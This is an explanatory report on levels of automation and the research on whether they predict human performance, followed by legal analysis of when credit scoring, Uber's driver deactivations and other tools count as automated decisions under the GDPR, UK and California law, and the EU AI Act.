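Comparing the three loan arrangements stage by stage is enough to rank them, without combining the grades. At every stage, the confirmation arrangement is at least as automated as the advisory one, and the cut-off arrangement is at least as automated as the confirmation one.

Other pairs of profiles can't be ordered this way. Suppose an employee at a second bank collects the documents, works out a score on paper and types it into a program. The program refuses everyone below the cut-off, sends the letters and gives the employee a list the next day. This profile is 0, 0, 4, 5, while the advisory arrangement, with selection at level 1, is 4, 5, 1, 0. The advisory arrangement is slightly more automated if the levels are averaged, at 2.5 against 2.25. The two tie at 5 if only the highest level counts, and the second bank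 is far more automated if only selection counts.

Each answer is defensible. Nobody at the second bank chooses to refuse anyone, but a person's assessment determines who falls below the cutoff. In the advisory arrangement, a person makes every choice after reading an assessment that only the software could produce. Stevens's warning about averaging ranks applies even more strongly here, because the ranks come from four different scales.

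The "degree of automation" is one attempt to recombine stages and levels. Wickens (2017) defends it as a tool for designers in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*. Automation has a higher degree if it reaches a higher level within a stage or extends to a later stage. This ranks many pairs of systems, but not pairs like the two banks, where one has more automation early on and the other has more at the end. Ranking those requires someone to decide which stage matters most, and that depends on the purpose of the grade. An auditor looking for errors in the credit data would start with acquisition and analysis, while a manager who wants to know how many refusals an officer could have prevented would look at selection and implementation.

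## Do levels of automation predict anything, and should they be kept?

Ranking procedures by level of automation is more useful if the rank predicts how the people involved will perform. Experiments have focused on four outcomes: how well the person and the computer perform together while the software works, how well the person copes when it fails, how heavy the workload feels, and how well the person knows what is going on (situation awareness).

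### The 1999 experiment

Endsley and Kaber tested their ten-level list by having thirty students work on a computer simulation that kept changing. The computer took over different combinations of monitoring, generating, selecting and implementing at different levels. The automation failed several times, and the researchers measured how well the students recovered.

According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people gained most when the computer did the implementing, but only under normal conditions. They recovered less well from a failure when they had been taken out of that role. When the computer chose the option, the work felt lighter and situation awareness was higher, but performance improved only slightly. Performance was significantly lower when the person and the computer shared the job of generating options than when either did it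 alone. Four of the ten levels (4, 5, 6 and 8) involve this kind of sharing, so moving up the list could make performance worse.

The effects therefore depended on which function the computer took over, which a single number does not show. A bank might move up a level by automating either its letters or its choices, but this experiment gives no reason to expect the same consequences.

### Pooling 18 experiments

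Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), expect more automation to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but to make performance worse when the automation fails. They compare this to a tree: the taller it is, the harder it falls. Three of them had tested the idea with Huiyang Li in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation.

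Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers worked with ranks. They ordered the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, counting either a higher level or a later stage as more automation. This rule can't rank a higher level at an early stage against a lower level at a late one, but none of the experiments made that comparison. The researchers then ordered the same conditions by their results, treating two as tied unless the difference was statistically significant.

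They compared the two orders using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the rankings are the same. Four conditions make six pairs, so if five pairs come in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
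| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The result for routine performance is the best supported. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. Five experiments found a loss of situation awareness, four found no effect and two found an improvement. These results show how consistently each outcome rose or fell, but not by how much, because a small significant difference counted the same as a large one.

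Ranking the levels also obscures some results of individual experiments. For Endsley and Kaber's experiment, the meta-analysis recorded a tau of 0.64 for routine performance but only 0.03 for recovery after a failure, although recovery did depend on who had been carrying out the actions. It recorded 0.80 for workload, meaning that workload tended to rise with automation, whereas Endsley and Kaber had reported lower workload when the computer chose the option. Both may be true, since the correlation covers the whole list of levels, but a designer who saw only the correlation would wrongly conclude that automating the choice increases workload.

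The meta-analysis claims, more specifically, that the danger lies in moving from automation that analyses information to automation that selects actions. Among the six experiments that compared the two, tau rose to 0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, which helps them if they have to take over. If this holds in a bank, then when the scoring software is down, officers who usually confirm recommendations should struggle more than officers who usually read scores and decide for themselves.

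The −0.90 is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Their values were −0.82 and −1, and both came from the same three researchers in Berlin, two of whom also worked on the meta-analysis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports one of the two. The claim is plausible, but other laboratories need to test it.

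A breakdown is also an unusual kind of failure for a lender. A loan officer notices when the scoring software goes down, but may confirm a wrong recommendation because it looks like any other. The meta-analysis counted errors like this as signs of poor situation awareness, and the evidence on situation awareness was more mixed.

### Nuclear control rooms

Most of the participants in these experiments were students doing laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and one of those gave military staff a task outside their expertise. In those four, the correlations with routine performance were −0.82, 0, 0 and 1. Three of the four measured situation awareness and found no effect. Only one measured performance after a breakdown, and it also found no effect.

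*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator, either manually or with one of three degrees of automated support. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the model predicts. The expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear.

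Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. Their best objection is that the "failure" was a valve in the plant that did not close, while the software that guided the crew through the procedure kept working. Such software may well make people better at managing faults in the plant, but the model predicts what happens when the software itself stops working or gives wrong advice. The equivalent mistake in a bank would be to test officers' dependence on a scoring program by giving them a forged payslip while the program runs normally.

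They also objected to how the experiment measured situation awareness. Operators were asked how important various plant readings were, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. This is a serious problem for the study's most surprising result, a significant improvement in awareness. The small sample, eight crews in each condition, might explain why no effect on failure performance appeared, but it would not explain that improvement. Finally, the operators' own ratings of how far they were out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern, and the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance in a failure.

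Other studies from the same line of research add to the doubts but don't settle them. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe a 2009 experiment in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers expected operators to lose track of what was happening. Experts identified and examined 17 events where this had probably happened, but they did not find the expected loss of performance. In a 2002 experiment on automated procedures, routine work became more efficient, as the model predicts, but workload, situation awareness and performance during failures stayed the same. However, most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the automated procedures.

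The prediction about workload has some support outside simple laboratory tasks. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, studied a complex control environment and found that people reported less workload at higher levels of automation, both in normal running and during disruption. The study did not test the other half of the trade-off, what happens when the automation fails, because the disruptions were in the work rather than the automation.

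The two sides still disagree about what a suitable test would be. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that definitions of automation failure can be too narrow as well as too broad, and uses three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow ones. The criticism is fair, because accidents rarely involve one component failing while everything else works. But if almost any problem counts as an automation failure, the model will inevitably be wrong about some of them.

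Levels predict routine performance fairly well in simple tasks. Their prediction about failures has moderate support in the laboratory, but there is little good evidence either way from experts doing realistic work. None of these studies measured how many decisions would have been different without the software, so even a successful prediction about workload or recovery would not show whether a level measures the software's influence.

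### Giving real work a level

An experimenter can build four versions of a system and order them by level of automation, but someone describing an existing workplace has to infer the level from what people and machines do there. One of the control-room studies shows how hard this can be.

In 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios by their level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check the classifications against records of the simulated plant. The records showed how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how often operators replaced an automatic action with a manual one. The researchers combined these figures into several indexes. One subtracted manual replacements from automatic actions, another used the time spent on each, and others ignored the manual work. The results differed from one another and from the experts'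 classifications, and the researchers could have given a scenario almost any level by choosing among the indexes.

The experts may have had a sound overall impression that no count captured, but another group could not have checked it. A bank would face a similar problem if its software made 900 small calculations per application and an officer made one decision. Counting actions would make the work look almost entirely automated, while grading only the final choice would make it look manual.

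Some airlines found that levels fitted their practice poorly. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US aviation working group, which found that several airlines' policies had begun with strict definitions of levels for pilots. Pilots can switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on separately and in different combinations, and some airlines concluded that these combinations could not be ranked on a single scale. They changed their policies to let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found levels useful, and nobody said yes. The workshop response is weak evidence, but the airlines were drawing on operational experience.

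A level is useful for describing practice only if it comes with a definition of the task and a rule for what to count. Without these, two observers can watch the same shift and justify quite different levels.

### Should designers give levels up?

In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department, concluded that levels of autonomy, "though attractive", had been unproductive as a scientific grounding for a development roadmap (quoted in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*). A roadmap based on levels measures progress by the level reached, so if this year's vehicle is at level 4, the next should reach level 6. But the next vehicle might be more useful if it stayed at level 4 and had a better display, which would not count as progress on the roadmap.

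Bradshaw and colleagues argued in 2013 that designers had believed damaging "myths of autonomy", which led to further misconceptions. One practical result, according to a rule of thumb credited to the roboticist Robin Murphy, is that robots in use fall short of the autonomy their designers aimed for, leaving people without good ways to coordinate with them. Designers who expect a robot to manage alone have little reason to build those ways in.

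Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich wanted to start from that coordination. A level describes how person and machine divide the work, whereas their method, coactive design, examines how each depends on the other and uses that to decide what to automate. For example, in the confirmation arrangement, the officer needs to know that a low score resulted from a missing bank statement, and the software needs a way to receive the statement when the officer finds it. A bank could supply both, one or neither and the arrangement would stay at level 5, but the officer's chance of correcting a mistaken refusal would change a great deal.

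This argument shows that levels leave out something important, but not that the division of work is unimportant. For example, an officer who receives an excellent explanation the morning after an automatic refusal had no chance to prevent the refusal.

David Kaber, who had helped design the 1999 scheme, opened a journal exchange on these questions in 2018. He acknowledged criticisms of levels, including that they do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. But he wanted to improve them by adding detailed descriptions of how people respond to each level, in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. According to Kaber's summary of the replies in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), Endsley agreed that levels were useful but wanted a model that covered more of a designer's choices. Her slides, *Situation awareness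 and the future of automation*, list the level alongside other choices, such as which function to automate and when the level should change during the work.

Wickens defended the degree of automation, but accepted that the model needed both simplifying and elaborating to explain why people's responses sometimes change abruptly from one level to the next. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies autonomous systems, saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes Sheridan, co-author of the original ten levels, as saying that a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective". He expected people to keep designing large systems mostly by experience, art, and trial and error.

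Jamieson and Skraaning doubted Kaber's remedy because they saw no reason why more detailed levels should predict any better. They also recalled a 1985 warning that methods for allocating work would depend on large amounts of data about human performance, which did not exist and probably never would. Kaber had also argued that designers should keep the levels until they had a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a poor predictor could mislead designers of dangerous systems whether or not a better one existed. Their objection seems right for a claim such as "level 4 is safer than level 6 here", but it matters less when a designer uses the list only to notice possibilities.

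Kaber's summary gives levels roughly that smaller role. It recommends an ordinary list of levels while a system is still a concept, to identify feasible ways of sharing the work, and more detailed descriptions once design begins. Once there are prototypes to test, it relies on other methods, including Johnson and colleagues' analysis of dependence. *Designing by Degree* extends an eight-level list from NASA and gives the levels descriptive names, so that designers, engineers, command staff and policymakers can discuss a design in shared terms. A list can serve these purposes without predicting anyone's performance. A bank choosing among the three loan arrangements could use one to notice a fourth, in which refusals are delayed two days to allow a veto, and then test it with officers.

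### Human control as a second dimension

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposes measuring human control separately from automation, with each on its own axis.

This produces four regions. Airbags and pacemakers combine high automation with low human control, because they must act before anyone could intervene. Riding a bicycle or playing the piano involves high human control and little automation, and much of the pleasure comes from doing it oneself. Clocks and mousetraps are low on both. Shneiderman wanted designers to aim for the fourth region, high on both, for most tasks that are complex and poorly understood. A surgical robot, for example, can let a surgeon make more precise incisions in hard-to-reach places.

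Neither more automation nor more human control is always better. Shneiderman cites the flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX as excessive automation. Its designers believed it could not fail, so they left it out of the user manual, and pilots had no training in switching to manual control. Aircraft also have a lock that makes flying safer by reducing the pilots' control. It stops them from using reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

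The second axis helps with cases that the ten levels rank badly. In Shneiderman's scheme, the bank whose software decides alone but lets the officer reverse a refusal the next morning can rate high on automation and also get credit for the officer's power to find and reverse mistakes. But two dimensions, like a stage profile, leave some pairs of systems without an order, such as when one has more automation and less control than the other.

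Both axes run from low to high, so a coder would need observable signs for each. For automation, the coder could record which stages the software completes without help and in what share of cases. Human control is harder to observe. The coder would have to establish whether the person can see what the software is doing, change its criteria beforehand, and stop or reverse its actions, and whether they have the knowledge and time to do so. Documents may show that an officer is allowed to reverse a refusal. To learn whether the officer could do so in practice, the coder might insert a few test applications with known errors and see whether the officer can find and correct them before the letters go out. The test would show only what the officer can do when prompted by an obvious error, so the coder would still need records of ordinary work to learn how often officers reverse refusals.

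The coder must also specify whose control the grade describes. In the cut-off arrangement, the officer has almost no control over an automatic refusal. A manager at head office who can move the cut-off has no say in any single case but can change hundreds of outcomes at once. The coder would grade the same software low on human control after interviewing the officer, and much higher after interviewing the manager.

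## When does the law treat a decision as made by a machine?

A coder can grade human control on a scale from low to high, but a court has to decide whether a legal rule covers a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, distinguishes decisions "based solely on automated processing" from those in which a person played a real part.

### The rule and its exceptions

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces legal limits on automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which stopped courts from assessing a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. An EU directive of 1995 turned this restriction into a general right. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, kept the right and added explicit references to profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.

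In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 of the GDPR applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the court read it as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person doesn't invoke it. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company relying on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The company must also disclose that it decides automatically and give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

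### Meaningful human involvement

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, a person's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful and "not a token review". A literal reading of "solely" would let a company escape the article by paying someone to press a button. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), an annotation of the Uber rulings discussed below, summarises two of the criteria for meaningful involvement: the reviewer must have the authority and the competence to change the decision. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, gives the third, which is that the reviewer must take account of all the relevant data.

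Each criterion excludes a different kind of empty review. A loan officer lacks authority if they must follow every recommendation, and lacks competence if they may overrule the software but don't know what the score measures. An officer with both could still have no grounds for disagreeing with the score if it is all they see. Authority here is close to formal authority as defined earlier, while the other two criteria affect whether the officer can use it.

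These criteria don't require a reviewer to disagree often. Under the guidelines, in a passage quoted in Dutch by Zwenneblog (2022), a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the result and takes other factors into account in the final decision. The officer who studied every file was therefore meaningfully involved, unlike the one who clicked without reading, even though both confirmed 98 out of 100 recommendations.

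The Dutch data protection authority went a little further in a draft it published for consultation in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the draft requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when warranted. An officer who approves a plainly mistaken refusal would fail this test, however wide their powers. But an inspector needs to find mistaken recommendations to apply the test, because a reviewer who never receives one has no reason to overrule the software.

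### The SCHUFA judgment

In *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the software and the people were in separate companies. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely consumers are to meet their payments and supplies the scores to lenders and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong.

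SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to disclose more. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

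SCHUFA argues that it supplies a forecast and the lender, which may know other things about the applicant, chooses whether to lend. On this view, the score is a preparatory act, and only the lender's refusal can be a decision. In terms of stages, SCHUFA does the analysis and the lender does the selection.

The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed after considering each of the three conditions. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says that the term may include a "measure" with significant effects. The court thought the concept broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.

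The court dealt with the second condition in one paragraph. SCHUFA produced the score by automated profiling, so the condition was met. An employee of the lender might have looked at the file, but that did not matter for this condition because the employee had no part in calculating the score, which was now being treated as the decision.

The Court of Justice considered the lender's behaviour under the third condition, the effect on the applicant. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases", so the score affected applicants significantly. The Court of Justice concluded that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit.

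The court supported this reading by appealing to the rule's purpose. If only the lender's refusal could count as an automated decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ. The lender might owe her an explanation, if its own refusal was automated, but generally could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

Credit scoring is still legal, but agencies whose scores play this role now need one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court had doubted whether German law provided one, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores rather than their production.

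The argument from purpose is strongest where three parties are involved, as the court stressed. It is weaker for a bank that calculates scores in-house, because the bank can explain its own formula and cannot shift responsibility to a second company. It remains unclear whether an internal score that officers nearly always follow is a separate decision. The older question of whether those officers are meaningfully involved would usually matter more.

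### Evidence that a lender draws strongly on a score

Whether SCHUFA makes decisions depends on what its customers do with its scores, so nobody can tell from its software. The Court of Justice did not investigate what customers did. It relied on the finding of the Wiesbaden court, which did not give a percentage for how often customers followed the scores.

A court that had to make such a finding itself might start with a lender's records. Suppose a lender refuses 194 of 200 applicants (97%) whose scores it considers insufficient. That is plausibly "almost all". A second lender buys the same scores but refuses only 110 of 200 similar applicants (55%), because its officers accept other evidence of reliable income. The agency would then be making a decision about the first lender's applicants but probably not about the second's, even though it used the same program for both. The threshold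 must lie somewhere between these two refusal rates, but the judgment does not specify where.

Even the 97% could overstate the scores' influence, because an applicant with heavy debts may get both a low score and a refusal that any careful officer would have given without seeing the score. If the first lender had its officers decide the same 200 applications with the scores hidden, and they refused 190, the scores would have added only four refusals overall. "Draws strongly" and "determining role" both sound like claims about causes, but the court relied on a finding about how often refusals followed low scores. A lender or an agency might use such a test to argue that reliance was weak, but the court had no evidence of this kind and did not say how much it would count.

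Written policies would still be useful evidence. A manual that requires the lender's officers to refuse anyone below a certain score is better evidence of reliance than the refusal rate alone. An instruction to consider each case individually is much weaker evidence that officers do so, since they may not follow it.

Courts and regulators have continued to apply Article 22 to credit checks. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

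### Uber's human reviewers

Uber both ran the software and employed the people who were supposed to check it. Four drivers lost access to their accounts after Uber accused them of fraud, and they argued that software had in effect dismissed them.

Uber said that its software first applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. A specialised team then investigated, following internal protocols that required its members to look at other facts as well. According to the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, Uber could deactivate an account only if two members of the team agreed. The district court accepted this description and found that there had been meaningful human intervention. As described, the process met the criteria, because the employees were specialists who could reject the software's suspicion and had information beyond its output.

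The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion in April 2023 for three of the four drivers. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer, reports that the judges did not find the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". One reason, according to the trade publication TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, was that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers in Kraków had. Another, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, was that the court had no examples or figures of cases in which the team contacted a driver after the first warning and used the conversation to decide whether to make the deactivation permanent.

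The fourth driver lost on this point. As BDK Advokati explain, nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed that driver before deactivating the account, and the court found the interview enough to make real human intervention plausible. Uber had therefore used the same general process to make solely automated decisions about three drivers but not about the fourth, so a single legal classification for the whole system would have been wrong for at least one of them.

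An interview is an imperfect sign of involvement, since a reviewer could study a file thoroughly without telephoning the driver, or telephone after making up their mind. But the court could verify the interview, while the rest of Uber's case was largely its own account of what its employees were supposed to do. The judges found that Uber had not shown that its reviewers read the other files rather than just clicking through them. They did not establish that the reviewers had failed to read them, so a company with careful reviewers and poor records could lose in the same way.

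Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", including meaningful human review. It added that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers whose accounts it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

The classification also determined who could demand an explanation, because the court limited the right to information about a decision's logic to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes, and points out that the Austrian authority had granted a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. In the fourth driver's case, for example, an interview may show that a person took part, but the driver does not learn from it how the software came to suspect fraud.

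In the same set of rulings, the court also considered the combined effect of many automated decisions. Uber's software sets a price for every ride, and one price rarely matters much to a driver's income. The court nevertheless found that the pricing system "taken as a whole" affected drivers considerably, because it made successive decisions that each had financial consequences. The outcome of a case can therefore depend on whether a court considers one ride or many. The foundation WIE International is now using similar reasoning in a class action. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its summons, it alleges that Uber breaks Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human intervention.

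### The fine of August 2026

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority led it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

The authority found that software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or customers' ratings were too low, and had permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the investigation, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". The 2023 dispute was about whether people had done enough, but here the authority concluded that they had done nothing at the point of decision. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little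 about its automatic decisions.

Uber rejects both the decision and the size of the fine. According to the Reuters journalist Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that its policies include human review and a chance for drivers to dispute suspensions. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It denied ever having automated permanent deactivation, including for low ratings. It also said that few drivers were affected and that it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

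These replies address different parts of the case. If Uber can show that people approved the permanent deactivations, it will contradict a central finding. The short length of the suspensions is relevant to whether their effects were significant, although a driver who depends on the app loses income from the first day. Letting drivers dispute a suspension protects them afterwards but does not involve a person in the original decision. The figure of 126 is relevant to the size of the fine, but it covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud.

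The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling when the European Data Protection Board published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* on 8 October 2026. According to that summary, Uber has stopped the practices in question.

### The United Kingdom and California

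Britain kept the EU's test for when a decision counts as automated but changed the rules for decisions that meet it. As Rijo explains, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Companies may now make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that involve sensitive data.

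British law defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, which puts into statute a test that EU regulators had set out in guidelines. Article 22A also requires anyone applying the definition to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, so how much the software contributed matters as well as what the reviewer did. The Act sets no amount of profiling above which a person's involvement stops being meaningful.

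The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, had already set out more detailed criteria in AI guidance written for the old Article 22. Reviewers were to weigh and interpret the software's recommendation, have the authority and competence to go against it, and consider additional factors. These criteria are close to the EU's and fit the new definition well. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it, so a credit agency cannot assume that its legal position is the same in Britain and the EU.

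California's privacy regulator finalised its own rules in July 2025, and businesses must comply with the duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, including those about lending, housing, jobs and health care. Technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement, so it isn't enough for software to do most of the work.

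A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. These are nearly the European criteria of competence, data and authority, but the consequences differ. California does not prohibit the decision, but a business has to notify people before using the technology, give them information about it on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

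The Californian definition also concerns the business that uses an output to make a decision. It would therefore be harder to apply than the SCHUFA judgment to a credit agency that only sells scores, even if every lender followed them.

### The proposed change to Article 22

The EU may soon relax Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. According to PPC Land, it would rewrite the article as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that a company may decide by software alone even if a person could have made the decision.

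That last point matters for the contract exception. A drivers' lawyer can currently argue that automatic deactivation is not necessary for a contract because an employee could have reviewed the case. The amendment would weaken this argument. It would not obviously change which decisions count as solely automated, so courts would still have to decide whether reviewers were meaningfully involved.

The amendment is not yet law. A separate part of the package, on the EU's AI Act, passed in July 2026. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the part that contains Article 22 had not by October 2026 reached trilogue, the negotiation between the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Until the two sides agree on a text, the current article and the SCHUFA judgment apply.

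### The three loan arrangements under each test

A refusal of credit is significant enough for all three tests, so the result depends on the person's part in the decision. The table is for a bank that runs the scoring software itself and uses no sensitive data.

| Arrangement | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D | California, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Not solely automated if the officer really weighs the other documents | Same, with attention to how far profiling settled the result | Outside the rules if the officer can interpret the score and analyses the other documents |
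| Confirmation | Depends on the officer's authority, competence and use of other data | Depends on the same facts and on the extent of profiling | Depends on whether the officer's review meets the definition of involvement |
| Cut-off, below the line | Solely automated; prohibited unless an exception applies | Solely automated; allowed with safeguards | Covered; the bank owes notice, information and, with exceptions, an opt-out |

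Applicants above the cut-off are in the same position as those in the advisory arrangement, provided the officer examines their files. The last column might not apply to a real bank in California, because the state's privacy law exempts personal data that a federal financial privacy law already covers.

If the bank bought its scores from an outside agency, the first row would change in the EU. Officers in the advisory arrangement could read every payslip and still refuse almost everyone with a low score. The agency's scores might then count as automated decisions, even if the bank's refusals counted as human ones. An applicant could demand that the agency explain the logic of the score, even though the bank had broken no rule about automation.

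The confirmation arrangement is the hardest to classify. The officer has formal authority, but the bank's procedure does not show whether they understand the score or look at anything else. Confirming takes one click and overriding requires a written reason, which gives the officer an incentive to agree but does not settle the question. To defend its classification, the bank would need records like those missing in the Uber case, showing what training the officers had, which documents they opened, and examples of files in which something besides the score changed the result.

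A bank might also try to avoid Article 22 by sending its automatic refusals to an officer for approval. Requiring this approval would lower the refusals from level 7 or above to level 5 on the ten-level scale. But they would still be solely automated in law if the officer had sixty to approve in an afternoon and saw only the scores.

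## When does the law count a tool that only influences a decision?

A loan officer who studies every file can keep a lender outside Article 22 of the GDPR, even if the credit score changes some decisions. Other rules apply once a tool has material influence, meaning that its output affects a decision enough to count in law even though a person makes the decision. Legislators and regulators have set this threshold at quite different levels.

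### The four exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on companies that supply or use "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including evaluating job applicants, deciding who is eligible for public benefits and assessing a person's creditworthiness. Under Article 6(3), the provider (broadly, the company that develops the system) may exempt a listed system if it is meant for one of four kinds of task.

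One exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting incoming documents by type or finding duplicates. Another covers improving work that a person has already completed, such as polishing a finished text. A provider may also exempt software that detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a check for inconsistencies in a teacher's marking. The last exemption covers preparatory tasks, such as indexing files before anyone assesses them.

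These tasks normally don't materially influence the outcome. According to the Act's preamble, a system avoids material influence if it has no impact on "the substance, and thereby the outcome" of the decision. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system needs to fit only one of the four tasks to be exempt, and there is no separate test of whether it is risky. But the Commission reads each exemption narrowly and in light of the condition about material influence. A provider therefore can't exempt a scoring tool by showing that it rarely changes a result, because scoring is not one of the four tasks. A provider also can't call a task procedural if the task affects the substance of the decision.

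A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which requires evaluating a person, so a credit score qualifies. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions about them from it. The person profiled doesn't have to be the one whose case is being decided. In one of the European Commission's examples, software checks hiring decisions for departures from company policy. That task could qualify for an exemption, but the system is high-risk because it also profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics.

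Providers classify their own systems. A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can check the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid its duties.

The classification depends on the intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission points out in the general part of the draft that ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. A customer who gives an exempt system a new, high-risk purpose may take on the provider's duties.

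The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and its page for the guidelines offers only that version. Businesses had until 23 July to suggest changes, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). A software vendor's blog post, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The rules for Annex III systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

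### Examples on either side of the line

The draft contains many examples of similar tools that fall on different sides of the line.

| Field | Can be exempt | Cannot be exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Job descriptions | Writes up tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has set | Works out the qualifications itself, or goes on to judge CVs against them |
| Job applications | Organises the contents of CVs in a searchable database | Scores or ranks the applicants |
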